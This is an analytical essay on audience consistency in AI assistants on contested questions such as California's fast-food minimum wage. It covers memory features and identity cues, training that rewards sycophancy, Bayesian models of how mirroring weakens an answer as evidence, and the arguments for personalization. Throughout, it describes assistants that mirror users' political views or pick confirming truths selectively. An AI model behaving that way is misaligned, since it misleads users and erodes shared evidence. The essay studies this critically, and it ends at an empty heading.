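# Consistency across audiences as a condition for trusting AI on contested questions

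## How an assistant comes to give different people different answers

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The developer surrounds the model with instructions, filters, search tools and, in most current products, a store of information about the individual user. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and some ask about politics. It is unclear how many, because surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8 to 40 percent, depending on how the pollster asks, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

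Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same article for every reader, an assistant writes a new answer for each person, usually in private, so two people can ask the same question, get different answers and never find out. This matters most for contested questions, on which large groups of a public disagree because they dispute the facts, hold different values, or both. An assistant has audience consistency if it gives the same substantive answer to such a question whatever group the asker belongs to. Tailoring is a change in the substance of an answer caused by what the assistant knows or infers about the asker. A shorter answer for a child, or one with farming examples for a farmer, is not tailoring if the claims and the verdict stay the same. Selective silence, where the assistant withholds from some askers what it tells others, is tailoring. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*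 (Timoneda, 2026) counts a refusal as one of the things an assistant can do to a user, since some users may get an answer where others get none.

### Three kinds of contested question

Some contested questions have a settled answer that part of the public rejects. The usual example is whether human activity is warming the climate. Other questions are still open among researchers, and an honest answer has to report their disagreement. A third kind concerns values, and people would still disagree about these questions even if they agreed on all the facts. Abortion and Catalan independence, two of Timoneda's test topics, are largely of this kind.

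Real questions tend to be mixtures, such as "Do minimum wage rises do more harm than good?" In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Economists have argued over the results ever since, though they agree that pay went up. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, puts the increase at about 7 percent, and a Berkeley working paper by Michael Reich, which Fortune (2026) reported, puts it at 11 percent. Prices rose too, by about 1.5 percent in Reich's paper. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, found an increase of 3.3 to 3.6 percent for restaurant food generally.

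The evidence on jobs is unsettled. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that after two years the state's limited-service restaurants employed about 3.5 percent fewer people than they would have without the law. Reich found no loss. Dube ran 32 versions of the calculation using the same two government data sets as Clemens and colleagues. The resulting estimates of the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages, ranged from −0.29 to +0.26. For a 7 percent wage rise, that means anything from roughly a 2 percent loss of jobs to a gain of nearly 2 percent.

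The estimate depends heavily on which other places are used to represent California without the law. A conventional comparison of California's change with the change elsewhere gives an elasticity of −0.19. Reweighting the comparison places so that their earlier path matches California's shrinks the figure to −0.04. Earlier research does not settle which estimate is right. Neumark and Shirley reviewed US studies of minimum wages and found that a clear majority of the estimates were negative, but that the results were less one-sided in low-wage industries, which surely include fast food.

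Even if everyone accepted the 3.5 percent, the original question would still be open, because how to weigh a lost job against a raise for those who keep theirs is a question of values that payroll data can't settle. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, described this trade-off when it examined a higher federal minimum wage in 2019. According to its report, *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, most low-wage workers' family incomes would rise and some families would leave poverty, while other workers would lose their jobs and some of their families would fall into poverty.

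Party predicts what US voters believe about the minimum wage's effect on jobs as well as what they care about. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 42 percent thought that minimum wage rises reduce the number of jobs and 34 percent thought they do not. Among Republicans, 61 percent thought they do and 23 percent thought they do not. Among Democrats, 26 percent thought they do and 44 percent thought they do not. Voters split 44 to 43 percent on whether a higher minimum wage or more entry-level jobs matters more, with 56 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans putting the wage first. An assistant that can work out the asker's party can therefore make a fair guess at which verdict will please them. It could deliver that verdict without a false sentence by opening with Clemens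 and colleagues for one asker and with Reich for another.

### How the asker's identity reaches the model

A language model has access to a user only through text. Before each answer, the product combines the developer's instructions, anything it has retrieved about the user, the conversation so far and the new question into a single text, and the model's output depends on all of it. An identity cue is anything in that text from which the assistant can infer the user's group or views. It can change the answer whether or not the user thought it was relevant.

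The plainest cues are things people say. A user may say they are conservative, or may just mention a church, a union or a hunting trip. Timoneda tested the less explicit kind of cue with scripted users who hinted at their politics in small talk, asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and finally asked the assistant to place them on an ideological scale from 0 to 10. The assistants were able to do this, and earlier research that Timoneda cites had already shown that models infer personal attributes with high accuracy from text that never states them.

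Loaded wording is also a cue. Someone who asks whether minimum wage hikes kill jobs has probably revealed something about their politics, as has someone who asks about a living wage. According to Timoneda, OpenAI checks for this effect by writing each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grading the answers for bias. But the effect of wording is hard to study because changing the words may also change the question. An assistant that gives employment figures to the first person and income figures to the second may only be answering what each of them asked. A cleaner test keeps the question fixed and varies the person asking it.

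Some cues reach a model without the user typing them. The Center for Information Technology Policy points out that models often have access to a user's full name, rough location and usage data even with memory switched off. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, however, mentions the account name only for users who let ChatGPT refer to their chat history. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks Meta AI for a weekend outing. It suggests a concert and a brunch based on the home location on their Facebook profile, the country-music videos they have been watching and its memory of a partner and two small children. Using these facts to plan an outing is harmless, but if the next question is about the minimum wage, they may well serve as a rough guide to how the person votes.

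### What current memory features do

Memory is a feature that carries information from a user's earlier conversations into later answers. ChatGPT's version began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model wrote mainly when a user told it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. In 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature on a stronger version of that process, according to its announcement, *Dreaming*.

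Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for context in these sources when that is likely to improve the response, rather than searching them all for every reply. Memory can also shape ChatGPT's web searches. OpenAI's example is a restaurant search, but if memory also shaped searches on a political question, two users could get answers based on different documents. A list of personal sources may appear below a reply, with a warning that it may not show every factor. Users can turn memory off or choose an unpersonalized temporary chat.

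Users write little of the stored material themselves. Researchers who analyzed 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users found that the system had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). About 28 percent contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. The entries date from the period of GPT-4o, an older model, so the exact shares may have changed, but the 2026 redesign relies more heavily on automatic collection than earlier versions did.

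Claude's memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts and saves topics as the user chats. By default, it does not store information about politics, religious beliefs, health, ethnicity and similar subjects, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who wants Claude to keep such information has to turn on a setting, and then sees a notice each time Claude saves some. This default limits only one of the ways a user's views can reach the model. The model still receives whatever the user says in the current conversation, and stored facts about someone's job, or the people and places in their life, may hint at the views that memory leaves out.

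Google's *Personal Intelligence* lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats. It is in beta, and Google does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Connecting the apps is off by default. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, writes that Gemini is meant to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but concedes that it can over-personalize. From hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, for example, it may wrongly conclude that a user loves golf, when they were there out of love for a son who plays. The user could easily spot that mistake if Gemini recommended golf clubs. They would find it much harder to spot a wrong guess about their politics that led Gemini to choose slightly different wage studies.

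### Why training rewards agreement

Training encourages models to adjust their answers to what they pick up about the asker. Once a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers have it write several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine, in the procedure Timoneda describes), and human raters rank them from best to worst. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first until its answers score highly on those predictions. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so agreement earns a higher score, and the habit carries over to people and topics absent from the model's training. This tendency to agree with or please the user is called sycophancy, and it can develop without anyone intending it. There is also a commercial incentive for it, since users in a study in the journal *Science*, which Columbia Journalism Review describes,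 rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the models that gave them.

Developers work against this by writing rules for political questions, adding standing instructions, and filtering what goes into the model or comes out of it. All six assistants in Timoneda's experiment agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while most kept their position on climate change, which suggests that restraint on politics comes from policy rather than an inability to tailor answers. Some tailoring is also policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the product should start from a middle position and that users should then be able to push it a long way toward their own. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a given answer.

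### Tailoring, chance and lean

An assistant can give two people different answers by chance, without tailoring them. Models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so one person who asks the same question twice will get two different texts, and on an unsettled question the second may stress what the first played down. Two friends who compare screenshots therefore can't tell from the difference alone whether their answers were tailored. To separate tailoring from chance, the Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put each question through their own accounts four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Two AI judges, unaware of which answers were personalized, scored each one from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). The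 gap between a user's two memory-off answers shows the effect of chance, and any additional gap between memory-on and memory-off answers points to memory. Preliminary results showed a small additional gap.

An assistant's average political lean is also separate from its consistency. An assistant that scores +1 on the same scale for every asker leans Republican but is perfectly consistent. Another that scores −1 for Democrats and +1 for Republicans averages zero when there are equal numbers of each. A test that looked only at the average would pass it as neutral, although it tells each side what that side wants to hear.

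Timoneda's notation helps to distinguish these. Let *u* be the political identity that the system infers and *t* the topic. The system's political behavior is then a policy, π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*), which covers whether it engages (*e*), what stance it takes (*s*), and what it conveys indirectly, for instance in how it phrases a refusal (*τ*). The user's inferred identity makes no difference when π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*) = π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *t*) for every *u*. This condition allows any political lean and, if π is a set of probabilities, it also allows answers to vary by chance, provided they vary in the same way for everybody.

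### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether an assistant must be consistent across audiences depends on whether the concern is people's trust in it or its trustworthiness. Trust is the feeling that one can rely on a source, while a source earns trustworthiness by behaving in a way that makes relying on it reasonable.

An assistant can easily seem fair to its users while giving them different answers. Columbia Journalism Review reports on twenty interviews in which every participant preferred getting news through AI to visiting a publisher's own site, in part because AI seemed less biased. The sample is small, but another study in the same article may help explain that impression. Researchers at MIT and Penn State studied the interactions of thirty-eight people and found that memory made models more sycophantic, and that models would mirror a user's political outlook. Someone whose assistant does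 this will probably find it fair because it shares their opinions, and they never see what it tells anyone else. Consistency does not guarantee trustworthiness either. An assistant that told everyone that California's law caused no job losses would pass any test of audience consistency, but a Republican would have some reason to distrust it because it would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

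## The case for giving everyone the same answer

The case for giving everyone the same answer starts from the premise that an answer is useful only if it depends on the facts. A bathroom scale is useful because its reading depends on the weight of the person standing on it. If it were rigged to show the weight each person hoped for, the reading would carry information only about people's hopes. Similarly, an assistant's answer to "Did California's $20 wage cost jobs?" is evidence about jobs only if it would probably have been different had the facts about jobs been different. To the extent that the answer depends on who is asking, it gives askers only information about themselves that they already have.

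Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "to the extent". An assistant's answer presumably depends on both the facts and who is asking, so the argument needs a way to work out how much evidence an answer still provides after a given amount of tailoring. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, in which experts copy one another.

### Experts who copy

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts take each side can mislead. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

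The proof uses Bayes' rule, under which someone who hears a report should multiply the odds they give a hypothesis H by the likelihood ratio. That is the probability of hearing the report if H is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if H is false. Write X and Y for two experts' each believing H. The ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H)].

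If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the second factor is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and only X's opinion counts. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y might agree with X 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, but the agreement adds no evidence if the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

An assistant's agreement should not change a user's confidence if the assistant agrees as readily when the user is wrong as when the user is right. Such an assistant might still do well on a test of accuracy. If it mirrors a labor economist's views, it will be right about as often as the economist is, but it will be of no use to the economist.

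Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who depend on a source often check it first, in which case their agreement is additional evidence. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, answers Lackey with the case of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Barnett asks whether an outsider could have been certain beforehand that the two would agree. If Chad copies blindly, the outsider could have been certain, and Chad's answer adds nothing. The outsider could not have been certain if Chad checks Beth's answer and catches half of her mistakes. Chad then agrees with all of Beth's right answers and only half of her wrong ones, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right.

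An assistant that moves toward a user's opinion may have reconsidered the question rather than flattered the user. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, assumes that a rational listener should treat a user's opinion as evidence. It compares how far a model's answer moves when the same evidence is presented neutrally, by a third party, and by the user, and counts as sycophancy only the extra movement caused by the user being the source. A restaurant owner who mentions having cut staff has given the assistant a small piece of evidence about the minimum wage. It becomes a problem if the assistant gives that evidence more weight because the owner wants it to.

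John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that this assumption is unsafe because people in the same field often share influences. The assumption is surely even less safe for an assistant that draws on memories of its user.

### What an answer is worth

A small model puts numbers on the loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the asker leans toward one. With probability *s* the assistant mirrors the asker, giving back the answer they lean toward. Otherwise it reports its own judgment, which is right with probability *a*. If the asker is right, the assistant agrees with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. If the asker is wrong, it agrees with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). The likelihood ratio of an agreeing answer is therefore

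[*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)].

If an assistant's own judgment on yes-or-no questions is right 90 percent of the time and it never mirrors the user's view, it is 9 times as likely to agree with a user who is right as with one who is wrong. That ratio falls to about 1.7 if the assistant mirrors half the time, and to 1 if it always mirrors.

A disagreeing answer, by contrast, can only have come from the assistant's own judgment. Its probability is (1 − *s*)*a* if the asker is wrong and (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if the asker is right. In the ratio of the two, (1 − *s*) cancels and leaves *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for any *s* below 1. The table is for an asker who is justifiably 60 percent confident and knows *s*.

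| Chance of mirroring (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Asker's confidence after agreement | How often the assistant disagrees | How often the asker ends on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 88% | 38% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 72% | 21% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 62% | 4% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | never | 60% |

If an assistant mirrors the asker even one time in ten, the likelihood ratio of its agreement falls by nearly half. If it mirrors one time in two, its agreement is weaker evidence than that of Chad, who catches only half of Beth's mistakes. Mirroring makes disagreement rarer but doesn't weaken it as evidence, so disagreement still lowers the asker's confidence from 60 percent to 14.

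People already reason this way about paid experts. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A report that the manufacturer paid for is weak evidence if it is favorable, but hard to dismiss if it is unfavorable.

The same asymmetry lets people on opposite sides recover part of the signal by comparing answers. Suppose the assistant has one underlying judgment and decides separately, with probability *s*, whether to mirror each of two opponents. If both get the same answer, the assistant must have contradicted one of them, so they know the answer has its full ratio of 9. This happens with probability 1 − *s*, or half the time when *s* is one half. If each hears their own view, they learn nothing about the question,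 only that the assistant mirrored at least one of them. People probably compare answers with allies more often than with opponents, but allies learn less from it. If two allies both hear the view they share, the ratio at the same *s* rises only from 1.7 to about 2.8, and it rises less if the same factors lead the assistant to mirror both of them.

An assistant's disagreement is informative only if it disagrees because of the facts. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is usually right if Beth is good at logic, but someone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing from his. Users would likewise learn nothing from the disagreement of an assistant that pushed back at random one time in six to seem independent. An assistant that always argued against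 them might help them practice for a debate, but the fact that it disagreed would be equally uninformative.

### Whether users can discount

Users who know how often an assistant mirrors their views (*s*) can discount its agreement, but they can't recover the information that mirroring removes. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant mirrors half the time will treat its agreement as a likelihood ratio of 9 and become 93 percent confident when only 72 percent is justified. Knowing *s* prevents that error. But the asker in the table discounts perfectly and still ends up on the right side only 75 percent of the time, instead of 90.

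Users also don't know *s*, and it is hard to work out from inside a conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and perfectly rational users. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion, heard one piece of evidence from the chatbot, and updated. With some fixed probability, the chatbot picked the reply that would most confirm the opinion just stated. Otherwise it reported one of two available facts at random. The study ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Among users who took the chatbot to be impartial, the share who became 99 percent sure of something false rose with every increase in sycophancy, reaching half when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

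Users who suspected sycophancy and estimated its rate as they went did much better. But when their chatbot flattered them between 10 and 50 percent of the time, they were still more likely to go badly wrong than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery was frequent enough for them to notice. Moderate tailoring may therefore be more dangerous to a careful user than blatant tailoring.

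Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped, but it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to tell. A chatbot that selected true facts did more damage to suspicious users than one that was free to invent facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. An assistant could select in the same way from the conflicting minimum wage studies. The simulated users are ideal reasoners, so Chandra and colleagues treat the users' performance as an upper limit on what to expect from people.

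*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers some evidence from people as well. It shows mathematically that when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, users on average get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in their initial hypothesis. In the paper's experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 over three rounds, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. It was found by 29.5 percent of those who saw examples from a preset random list, but only 5.9 percent of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot. That was close to the 8.4 percent who found it with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses.

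A chatbot told to flatter users, but not told which examples to choose, did no worse than the unmodified one, at 11.8 percent. The choice of evidence may matter more than a warm tone. A number puzzle is very different from politics, and people in the random group were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. But most people who used the default chatbot still ended up with the wrong rule, even though nobody had a stake in it.

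### What fact-checking, education and deliberation need

People often ask for a fact-check to settle an argument, so the other party has to be able to treat the verdict as evidence. Suppose an assistant tells a user that the wage law cost jobs, and the user shows this to an opponent. If the opponent knows that the assistant tends to agree with whoever is asking, they should give the statement the ratio for agreement, perhaps 1.7, however confident it sounds. An assistant that checks facts therefore has to give everyone the same verdict, based on the same evidence, so that either side can cite it to the other.

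*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) makes a similar point about disinformation, a concept that presupposes a body of common evidence against which a public can check claims. In Sarkar's thought experiment, AI generates everything that each person reads and watches, so little common evidence remains for a false claim to contradict. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that personalized feeds can weaken the shared information environment on which democratic discussion depends, and that fact-checking tools can protect it. A fact-checking tool that tailored its verdicts to each user could weaken that environment as well as protect it.

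Much more variation is acceptable in education. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI tutors to adapt their methods to what each learner knows and how they like to learn, which is consistent with the evidential argument. Two students can have different explanations, exercises and examples, as long as both could then pass the same exam. But students need correction, and mirroring removes it. A good tutor may need to know what a student believes in order to challenge it. Sarkar imagines one that brings up conflicting evidence and tailors its challenges to the learner's blind spots. Knowing a learner's opinion doesn't guarantee better teaching, however. In the number experiment, a chatbot that chose examples to challenge each person's guess led only 14.1 percent to the rule, about half the rate of the random list.

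Deliberation, in which people with different views reason together toward a decision, requires common knowledge as well as matching answers. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared knowledge, which everyone has, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone has it, knows that everyone knows this, and so on. In Andersen's tale, the townsfolk could all see that the emperor was naked, but they could act on it only after a child said so aloud and made it common knowledge.

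Since no one can think through an endless chain, Ye and colleagues follow David Lewis and Herbert Clark in looking for a public basis from which people can infer the first few links. A fact is common ground if some event meets three conditions: everyone knows the event happened, it shows everyone that everyone knows it happened, and it shows everyone the fact. An electoral commission's announcement of the winner meets all three. A private chat fails the second, even if the assistant gives a million other people the same answer. Consistency by itself produces only shared knowledge. Common knowledge also requires users to have good reason to believe that the assistant is consistent, for instance because the developer publishes its answers or outsiders regularly compare them.

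Giving everyone the same answer matters because negotiation usually starts from a joint understanding of what is in dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI system that proposes statements to a group and revises them in response to criticism. Such a system can produce a statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on, but the statement would be useless if each member had a different version. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, worry about a further stage, in which each pairing of a person with an AI becomes a bubble with its own tests of what is true. They present this as a hypothesis about what could happen. People in that position might not even agree on how to find out who was right.

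On questions of value, the case for giving everyone the same answer rests mostly on this need for common ground. If there is no correct way to weigh a lost job against a raise, there is no accuracy *a* to put into the model, and the evidential argument applies only to the answer's factual claims. But people deliberating about the minimum wage still need to know that their opponents have heard the same considerations.

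### Speaking to both sides at once

So far *s* has been taken as given, but requiring one answer for everyone might also change how honest that answer is. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows a fact and two listeners who don't. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and nobody can verify it. A listener can believe the speaker only if the speaker would gain nothing by lying, whatever the fact turned out to be. This has to be true for each listener separately when the speaker talks to them in private, but in public only the sum of the speaker's incentives toward the two listeners matters.

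An example with invented numbers shows why giving everyone the same answer can help. Suppose an AI company gains 2 by telling a group of users what they want to hear rather than the opposite, and gains 1 by telling them the truth rather than a falsehood. One group wants to hear that the wage law reduced employment, and the other wants to hear that it didn't. The company gains 3 by being honest with the group the truth pleases, and loses 1 by being honest with the group it displeases. In private, then, it tells each group what that group likes to hear, and neither can learn anything from the answer. With a single public answer, the company gains 3 − 1 = 2 by being honest, because the rewards for flattering the two groups cancel out and only the rewards for accuracy remain. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a politician who cannot credibly claim to side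 with either liberal or conservative constituents in private, but may be able to do so in front of both.

Something similar could happen in training without the company planning it. If raters from both sides score the same text, the approval it gains by pleasing one side is offset by the approval it loses from the other.

The cancellation depends on the two audiences mattering about equally. If the gain from pleasing the first group rises to 5, an unwelcome truth loses the company 4 with that group and gains it only 3 with the second. The company then does better by announcing that jobs fell, whether or not they did. An assistant whose paying customers lean one way could tell everyone the same thing and still flatter those customers.

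An audience can also make a speaker less informative, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. People write franker letters of recommendation when the subject won't read them, and a treaty negotiation held entirely in public might produce only posturing. But in their simple model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest with both in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this doesn't always hold with three kinds of speaker instead of two, because a speaker can then convey information in private even when no public statement is credible. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov confirmed in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* that adding a second audience changes what a speaker tells the first.

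For assistants, the most likely form of subversion is bland answers. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who won't reveal which of two employees will get a promotion, because both will stay as long as neither knows. A company under pressure to say the same thing to everyone might similarly have its assistant say little to anyone. An assistant that refused every question about the minimum wage would be consistent but unhelpful.

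In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls sets a related requirement that principles of justice be public, meaning that citizens accept them knowing that everyone else accepts the same ones. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so the requirement applies to a commercial product only by analogy. The analogy becomes stronger as public life comes to depend more on a few assistants.

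Applied this way, the publicity condition rules out covert mirroring. A company could hardly announce that its assistant tells each user what their side likes to hear, because users who believed the announcement would stop giving the assistant's agreement any weight. But the condition applies to the company's rule, which can be public without producing identical answers. A rule of giving each user the best case for their own side, and telling them so, might pass. The case for giving everyone the same answer therefore also requires the evidential argument or the need for common knowledge.

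### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is at most a necessary condition for trust, since a source can be wrong in the same way for everyone. With no mirroring, the model's likelihood ratio is *a*/(1 − *a*). An assistant that is right 60 percent of the time has a ratio of 1.5, and one that is right half the time provides no evidence, however evenly it treats its users. The asker from the table, who began at 60 percent, would do better with an assistant that is 90 percent accurate and mirrors half the time than with a perfectly consistent one that is 60 percent accurate. The consistent assistant would have to be right 75 percent of the time to do as well. So a developer who made an assistant consistent but much less accurate would leave users worse off. The model also gives some reason to doubt that consistency is necessary, because an assistant that sometimes mirrors still supplies some evidence,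 although users can't take its agreement at face value.

A consistent assistant also repeats its mistakes to everyone who asks. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time, and one person who judges by its head movements, which works equally well. If the millions say male and the one says female, an onlooker has no reason to favor either answer, because everyone using the strut was bound to agree. Similarly, if millions of people each asked one consistent assistant whether the wage law cost jobs, their agreement would count as a single opinion.

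Users' agreement with an AI assistant's answer would be stronger evidence for that answer if some of them had checked it. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate about disagreement and deference to experts, describes two experts who form the same belief after reading the same new book. Because each uses their own training to assess the book, the second expert's agreement still adds some support. A labor economist who tests an assistant's claim against payroll data adds support in the same way, while a user who merely repeats the claim does not.

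## The case for fitting answers to the person

Anyone who wants an assistant to give everybody the same answer has to decide whose idea of a good answer it will follow. Supporters of personalization argue that no choice is neutral, and that the usual one, a kind of average of raters' preferences, treats many users badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes this argument at length.

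### What averaging does to preferences

When developers train a model on human rankings, they pool many raters' judgments into a single reward, a score for how good an answer is. The procedure treats disagreement among raters as noise. Gârbacea thinks much of this disagreement reflects real differences in what people need, such as whether they want a concise definition or a detailed explanation with examples. The preferences of a few thousand raters also shape answers for billions of people.

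Averaging raters' preferences can go wrong in two ways, which Gârbacea doesn't clearly separate. If a preference is a matter of degree, the average may suit nobody. Suppose half the raters want answers of 100 words and half want 900. A model that aims for the average writes 500 words, which is too long for the first group and too short for the second. If the choice is between two distinct kinds of answer, however, the model learns to give the kind most raters prefer. In Gârbacea's example, 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer nuanced caveats, so training favors directness and only the minority is poorly served. The paper's claim that an averaged reward serves no actual user particularly well fits the first case but not the second.

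The claim becomes more plausible as the number of preferences grows. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and style. Only about 22 percent of them (0.6³) are in the majority on all three, so a model that always sided with the majority would disappoint nearly four in five users on at least one. About 6 percent would be in the minority on all three. Gârbacea expects people outside the English-speaking, Western, educated groups that supply most of the ratings to lose the most, and cites research in which models predicted minority raters' preferences badly even after capturing the majority's.

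Gârbacea also argues that no method of aggregation is value-neutral, and borrows support from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and proved that none can meet four modest conditions at once:

- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so must the group.
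- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person may dictate the result.

Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly, because reward training fits continuous scores, while the theorem is about rules that combine rankings. Only a weaker point carries over, that whoever designs the aggregation has to decide whose preferences count and for how much.

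This argument is weak when the question has a factual answer. A person's preferences are relevant to how technical the answer should be and how to weigh a lost job against a raise, but not to whether California's fast-food chains cut jobs.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps some people and harms nobody, because users with minority preferences gain and everyone else keeps the service they had. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 percent. Gârbacea also cites Kirk and colleagues (2023) for an argument from autonomy, that people should be able to define their own values instead of having the dominant ones imposed on them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, similarly observe that most users have little influence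 over how developers build these systems, and that personalization gives them some.

The Pareto claim is based only on what each user gets from their own conversations. If personalization changes the verdict on a contested question, it harms the user's opponents, who lose a source that both sides could have cited.

### What it means to steer a model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define one form of personalization in *Position*. They call a model steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a question and any attribute in the set, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. An attribute can be a culture, a value, or a philosophical or political school of thought. An answer faithfully reflects an attribute if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. For example, if asked about the minimum wage from a libertarian perspective, such a model might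 stress the freedom of workers and employers to agree on their own terms. If asked from a social democratic perspective, it might stress the weak bargaining position of fast-food workers.

The argument for making models steerable is that a model trained to keep one outlook, whatever users ask, is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. Steering also has uses besides hearing one's own side. Sorensen and colleagues mention creative writing and deliberation, and someone preparing for a debate may want the best case for the view they oppose.

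Somebody still has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding hate speech. They also warn that broadly defined attributes can hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent. Party is one such attribute. Republicans in the Napolitan survey were divided on whether minimum wage rises lead to job losses, so a model has no single Republican answer to reflect.

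The simplest way to steer a model is to put an instruction or a description of the user into the text it receives, as memory features already do. This requires no change to the model, and users can read the description if the product shows it to them. But space for the description is limited, and Gârbacea thinks this method shapes the surface of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. A developer can instead train a small add-on for each user and leave most of the model unchanged. S-LoRA, a system Gârbacea cites, serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor.

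A third method gives each user their own reward, made up of a shared part and an individual part. In the simplest version the two parts add together:

*r*(*x*, *y*, *u*) = *r*<sub>shared</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *r*<sub>individual</sub>(*x*, *y*, *u*),

where *y* is the answer and *u* is the user. Nothing in this sum protects accuracy. An answer that loses 2 points on the shared part for being misleading, and gains 3 on the individual part for pleasing the user, comes out ahead. A developer who wants accuracy to stay the same for everyone has to make it a constraint that no amount of individual reward can outweigh.

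### What bounded personalization would bound

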